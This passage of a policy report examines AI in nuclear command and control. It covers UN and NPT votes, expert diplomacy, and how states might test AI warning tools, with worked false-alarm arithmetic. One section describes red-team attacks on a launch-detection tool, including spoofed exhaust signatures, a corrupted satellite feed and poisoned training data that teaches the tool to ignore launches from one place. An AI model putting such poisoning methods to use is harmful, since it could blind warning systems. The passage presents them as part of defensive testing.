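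France, Britain and the United States voted against the General Assembly resolution, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. The vote was not necessarily a retreat from human control, since the Assembly asked for control over entire NC3 systems, which is more than France, Britain or the United States had promised, and described the measure as temporary until states eliminate all nuclear weapons. China was not among the nine opponents, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only votes against, so it does not show whether China voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

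A milder resolution on military AI in general passed the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the U.S. delegation now warned of a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The milder resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, which, according to Klare (2026), the United States did not attend.

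| State | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | AI wording at the 2026 NPT conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Did not endorse | Not among opponents | Neither opposed nor abstained | No reported objection |
| France | Endorsed | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | No reported objection |
| Russia | Did not endorse | Against | Against | Objected |
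| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | No reported objection |
| United States | Endorsed | Against | Against | No reported objection |

The NPT review conference in April and May 2026 came close to including language on AI in its final draft. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland, South Korea and others supported human control of NC3. A draft of 13 May referred to the risks of AI and other emerging technologies. Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary, and the final draft omitted the subject.

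Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question of human responsibility open as a bargaining chip. That seems too broad, because Rauf's *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), which compares the drafts from the 2026 NPT Review Conference, reports that only Russia opposed the AI language. The language would not have taken effect in any case, because the conference ended without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the conference president called a paragraph about Iran a very important reason for that outcome.

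### What private experts can do

A Russian diplomat at a P5 meeting cannot easily say that Russia's warning software might fail, because the other states would take it as an official admission. But retired Russian and American officers in a Track 2 meeting can discuss how such software might fail in general.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, have convened private experts from the five states since 2021. At their online meeting in June 2024, the experts said governments avoided the subject for reasons including confidentiality, competition and a belief that the technology was immature, and that some even denied there were risks. They still thought a joint P5 declaration on human control was achievable, arguing that the five had already made similar statements separately or in a group of three. This was optimistic, since only a month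 earlier a US State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge. China did so that November, in its statement with the United States, but Russia does not appear to have followed.

The group met again in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024, a day after officials had discussed doctrines in Dubai. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) sets out what the convenors took from the discussion, which included conflicting views. Besides the crisis channel, it recommends:

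- adding AI terms to the P5's glossary of nuclear terms;
- joint guidelines against AI that could start a pre-emptive strike automatically on the basis of a prediction;
- regular meetings of senior military leaders and diplomats on AI;
- giving the subject to a new experts' track attached to the P5 process;
- common test standards and national safety reviews.

The glossary looks like the easiest of these. The five governments set up a working group on it in 2011, China led the work, and they presented a first edition in 2015. That was slow for a list of definitions, but they finished it. The summary's recommendation that no military use neural networks at all, because they are unpredictable, looks harder to achieve. Armed forces already use them to analyse images, and none of the five governments has come close to accepting such a ban.

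Track 2 ideas reach governments when participants brief officials they know, when some of them later return to government, and when convenors send summaries to ministries. Shah warns that the P5 should not assume the right officials ever see this work, and suggests regular sessions in which the main Track 2 organisers present their findings to all five delegations. These sessions would require few resources and make it much easier to tell which proposals governments had considered and rejected.

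Unofficial contact has helped change nuclear policy before. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Many American officials had doubted that the Soviet Union would ever admit foreigners with instruments. Two years later the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. Mikhail Gorbachev's wider opening to the West was probably the larger cause, and the Soviet Academy was a state body that could act on the idea directly. Still, the scientists had shown that such monitoring was possible before the governments agreed to it.

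No comparable case is documented for AI in NC3. The Lima statement comes closest, since American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI for years before it, including in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in 2019. Neither government has publicly credited those talks with producing the statement. Some current meetings also cover less sensitive subjects. American and Chinese experts met in Vienna in December 2025 to discuss AI and civil nuclear energy, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

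### The states outside the P5

Even a successful P5 agreement would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The omission matters most in South Asia, where missiles could arrive within minutes, leaving very little time to find a mistake by an AI warning tool. Bringing India and Pakistan into the P5 process would be difficult because the five meet as the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which neither country has joined.

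They don't need to join it to adopt the same measures. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, and a 2005 agreement requires each to give the other at least three days' notice of a ballistic missile test. They could add an AI incident notice to those arrangements without settling their status. Israel and North Korea are harder cases. Israel will not discuss the command of weapons it does not acknowledge having, and North Korea has advertised an automatic response as part of its deterrent. The most that anyone could propose to them is probably a working hotline that they could use without describing their own systems.

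## Testing and evaluating AI before it enters nuclear systems

Testing gives a state a chance to find faults in its AI before the AI goes wrong, whereas the state can send an incident notice only afterward. A state can also start testing without a rival's agreement. One of the five principles in Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is that states can reduce the risks of their own AI.

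The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) grew out of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. Several of them called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A general certificate of quality is therefore nearly useless for judging whether a model suits a particular nuclear job, so the Federation wants a separate testing regime for nuclear uses, with different tests for each one.

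### What a state would commit to

Suppose an air force wants an AI tool to flag possible missile launches in infrared satellite data. Under a testing norm, it would first run the tool on recorded and simulated data that the developers had never seen, including sunlit clouds like those that set off a false alarm in the Soviet warning system in 1983. It would also set the pass mark before the test, because people who choose a pass mark after seeing the score tend to set it just low enough for the tool to pass.

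A red team (testers who play the enemy) would then try to deceive the tool. They might light fires that resemble a missile's exhaust, corrupt the satellite feed, or plant examples in the training data that teach the tool to ignore launches from one place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes observing how both the operators and the software behave under such attacks.

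The same memo calls for trials with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. An air force could put forty crews through the same night shift, half of them using the AI tool, and count how many false alarms each crew passes up the chain. Because of automation bias, a tool with an excellent laboratory score could increase that number. But crews in an exercise expect trouble, so they are probably more suspicious than they would be on a quiet night in their fifth year with the tool. Airports handle a similar problem by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that staff check during normal shifts. Doing that on live nuclear warning screens would risk repeating the accident of November 1979, when a training scenario looked like a real attack.

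The air force would also retest after every update, since retraining a model to fix one error can change its behaviour elsewhere. If a full trial takes three months and the developer releases a new version every month, installing each release immediately would put untested versions into service. The air force would have to accept updates rarely, and switch the tool off when a security repair was too urgent to wait for tests. The Federation's 2026 proposals also call for new testing and authorisation before a tool moves to a more sensitive function. A program that summarises maintenance logs might be used to summarise warning reports without any change to its code, but a mistake would then matter far more.

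Finally, someone must have the authority to withdraw the tool without asking the managers who bought it. This authority is of little use if the air force has already cut the analysts whose work the tool took over, so crews would need to practice regularly without the tool.

### Why passing a test proves so little

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the first of these tests would be. Suppose the warning system screens 10,000 events a year, such as rocket launches, fires and bright reflections, and mistakes one in a million for an attack. It would raise 0.01 false alarms a year, or one a century. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 0.001 and that the system detects 99% of attacks, which gives 0.00099 true alarms a year. The chance that a given alarm is real is then 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.01), or about 9%, even though the system raises only one false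 alarm a century.

| Invented case | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 9% | 3 million |
| A tenth of the false alarms | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 50% | 30 million |
| A tense year with a 5% chance of attack | 0.01 | 0.0495 | 83% | 3 million |

The last column shows how many trials would establish the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of no errors in N independent trials would be (1 − 0.000001)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about three million. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. At 10,000 events a year, three million trials would take 300 years of normal operation. A simulator could produce them much faster, but the trials have to be independent, so three million variations on one simulated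 cloud would count as far fewer than three million trials.

Showing that the system detects 99% of launches is much easier, because 299 detections in a row would be enough and satellites can watch plenty of missile tests, space rockets and conventional missiles. But the system could detect every one of those launches and still fail in a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of missiles, decoys and jamming, and perhaps some sensors already destroyed.

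The tense year in the table poses a different problem. The tool and its test score are the same as in the first row, but an alarm means something quite different because its meaning depends on the chance of an attack, which no software test can measure. Agahi (2026) makes the related point in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

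Adversaries can also change how often a system makes errors. Unlike the clouds that can cause false satellite readings, an enemy can adapt by building another decoy if the first one fails, so even a well-supported error rate may be out of date within a year.

Other failures appear only when the parts of NC3 work together. In June 1980, NORAD's computers continually sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines worked, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some zeros with twos, and the command posts' screens showed the test messages as missiles on the way. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked with the sensor sites, which had detected nothing.

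AI tools could pass errors along in a similar way. Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that no current simulation can capture how all of NC3 would work in a real crisis. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, which seems right because they can reveal dangerous interactions but can't rule out others.

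### What the April 2025 workshop found

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society specialists in Washington. IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists serving NC3 officials from the Pentagon and the Air Force among the participants, along with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir.

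Participants worked through four imagined futures from *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, by Mishra, Reiner and Randall. The futures are built around two uncertainties, how much AI states put into NC3 and how strong the international rules are. In the "AI Stability Zone", states use a lot of AI under strict common rules. In the "AI Arms Race", they use a lot with almost no rules. In "Human-Controlled Stability", states limit AI to supporting tasks such as logistics. In "Asymmetric Instability", the United States and China hold back but Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not. The groups discussed what each future would mean for strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting.

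The workshop gathered expert judgement and did not test any system. The organisers used hypothetical cases partly to keep classified information out of the discussion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) concludes that no existing framework credibly covers certification and verification of AI in military systems, much less in NC3. A secret framework might exist, but some of those invited would probably have known about it, so the finding deserves some weight.

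Philip Reiner also reported that NC3 operators were reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they distrusted the data. That reluctance is a useful safeguard while no agreed tests exist. The project's second phase is meant to help establish testing and evaluation standards, and the workshop's organisers want war games designed for AI in NC3 to stress-test decision-support tools. IST staff discussed emerging findings at US Strategic Command's annual symposium in the summer of 2026 (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

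### How well-tested AI could reduce error

The second row of the table also gives the best argument for using AI. If a tool cut false alarms by a factor of ten, an alarm would go from probably false to as likely to be real as false. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare a suspicious heat source with the known signatures of missiles, or detect readings typical of a broken sensor.

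Such a tool might have caught the 1980 fault, since the number of missiles on the screens kept changing while no sensor reported a launch. But a simple rule comparing the screens with the sensor reports would have caught it too. Testers should compare an AI tool with the best simple alternative, not just with the current system. They should also count how many real missiles the tool filters out, because it can always reduce false alarms by filtering out more detections.

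A good test record could make officers less likely to question a tool when it is wrong. Messmer notes that Stanislav Petrov knew the Soviet warning system was new and relatively untested, which gave him a reason to doubt it. An officer whose tool had passed three million trials would have much less reason to doubt it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That is plausible if their experience includes seeing the AI make mistakes, so officers should train on the cases the tool got wrong as well as learn its test score.

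The benefits are easier to get outside warning and decision support. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes lower-risk uses as those with small stakes, time for human review, clear success criteria and a way to isolate failures. Predictive maintenance fits well because engineers can inspect the part and check whether the tool was right. A tool that estimates how Russia's president would respond to a limited strike meets none of these conditions.

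### Frameworks, fail-safe reviews and a moratorium

The Federation's memo proposes a risk-assessment framework for checking AI systems before deployment. Several US defence and nuclear agencies would write it, and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it with Strategic Command. The memo would also bring the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the nuclear arsenal. This would involve AI specialists before the military commits to a design. The weakness is that the department that wants the tool would also assess it. Independent audits and regular reporting on AI in nuclear operations, which Kimball calls for in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, would help.

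A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a whole nuclear enterprise for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take account of AI, including its use in intelligence and cyber operations. It warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, such as the assumption that technologies can be adequately tested. A review of this breadth is the best hope of finding a fault like the one in 1980. But a model could change many times between reviews, so they cannot replace a check on each new version.

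The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (November 2023) proposed a moratorium on high-risk models in NC3, using a risk score to identify them. No P5 government appears to have adopted it. The network has since explored a wider set of options. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, accepts that cautious integration could help somewhat with gathering intelligence and understanding a situation. The network's *Firebreaks* project, with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, is to produce a menu of specific measures. This work is compatible with the moratorium, which Saltini aimed only at high-risk models, but the moratorium no longer looks like the network's main proposal.

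The main difference between the moratorium and the framework is the burden of proof. Under a framework, officials may approve a tool because tests found nothing wrong, while a moratorium keeps it out until someone shows that it is safe. The arithmetic above is a reason to prefer the moratorium for the most dangerous uses. Testers could at least describe three million trials of a launch detector, but they could not even agree on what counts as an error for a language model that advises a president in a crisis. States could apply a framework to narrow tools, keep general models out of warning and presidential advice for now, and use fail-safe reviews to check whether those models have entered anyway. These reviews matter because even in the workshop's imagined future of strict limits, AI slips into intelligence filtering without anyone fully appreciating the consequences.

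### Whether to share test standards

Shared testing standards might make AI in NC3 seem acceptable. Contractors could use a passing result to sell their systems, and governments could cite certification to answer critics. This concern is strongest when a standard only lists which tests to run, because almost any system can complete them. Setting a pass mark and ruling out some uses regardless of score would reduce the concern. Refusing to write standards would not keep AI out of NC3, since parts of it already use AI.

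The other worry is that an enemy could use the standards to work out where to attack. If the list of decoys that a tool must recognise is published, an enemy can try decoys that aren't on it. States could share their methods, such as how to run a trial with tired crews, and keep the results, thresholds and part of the test data secret. Keeping some test data secret would also stop developers from training a tool to pass the known tests.

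Sharing this much is in a state's own interest, because a false alarm in another country could lead to a missile attack on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds that nuclear-armed states seem more likely to integrate AI dangerously when they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. Governments in that position may have the most to learn, but they will not want to wait for years of trials. States have tried to improve a rival's nuclear safety before. In the 1960s American officials openly described the principle of the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons but kept the designs secret, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own locks.
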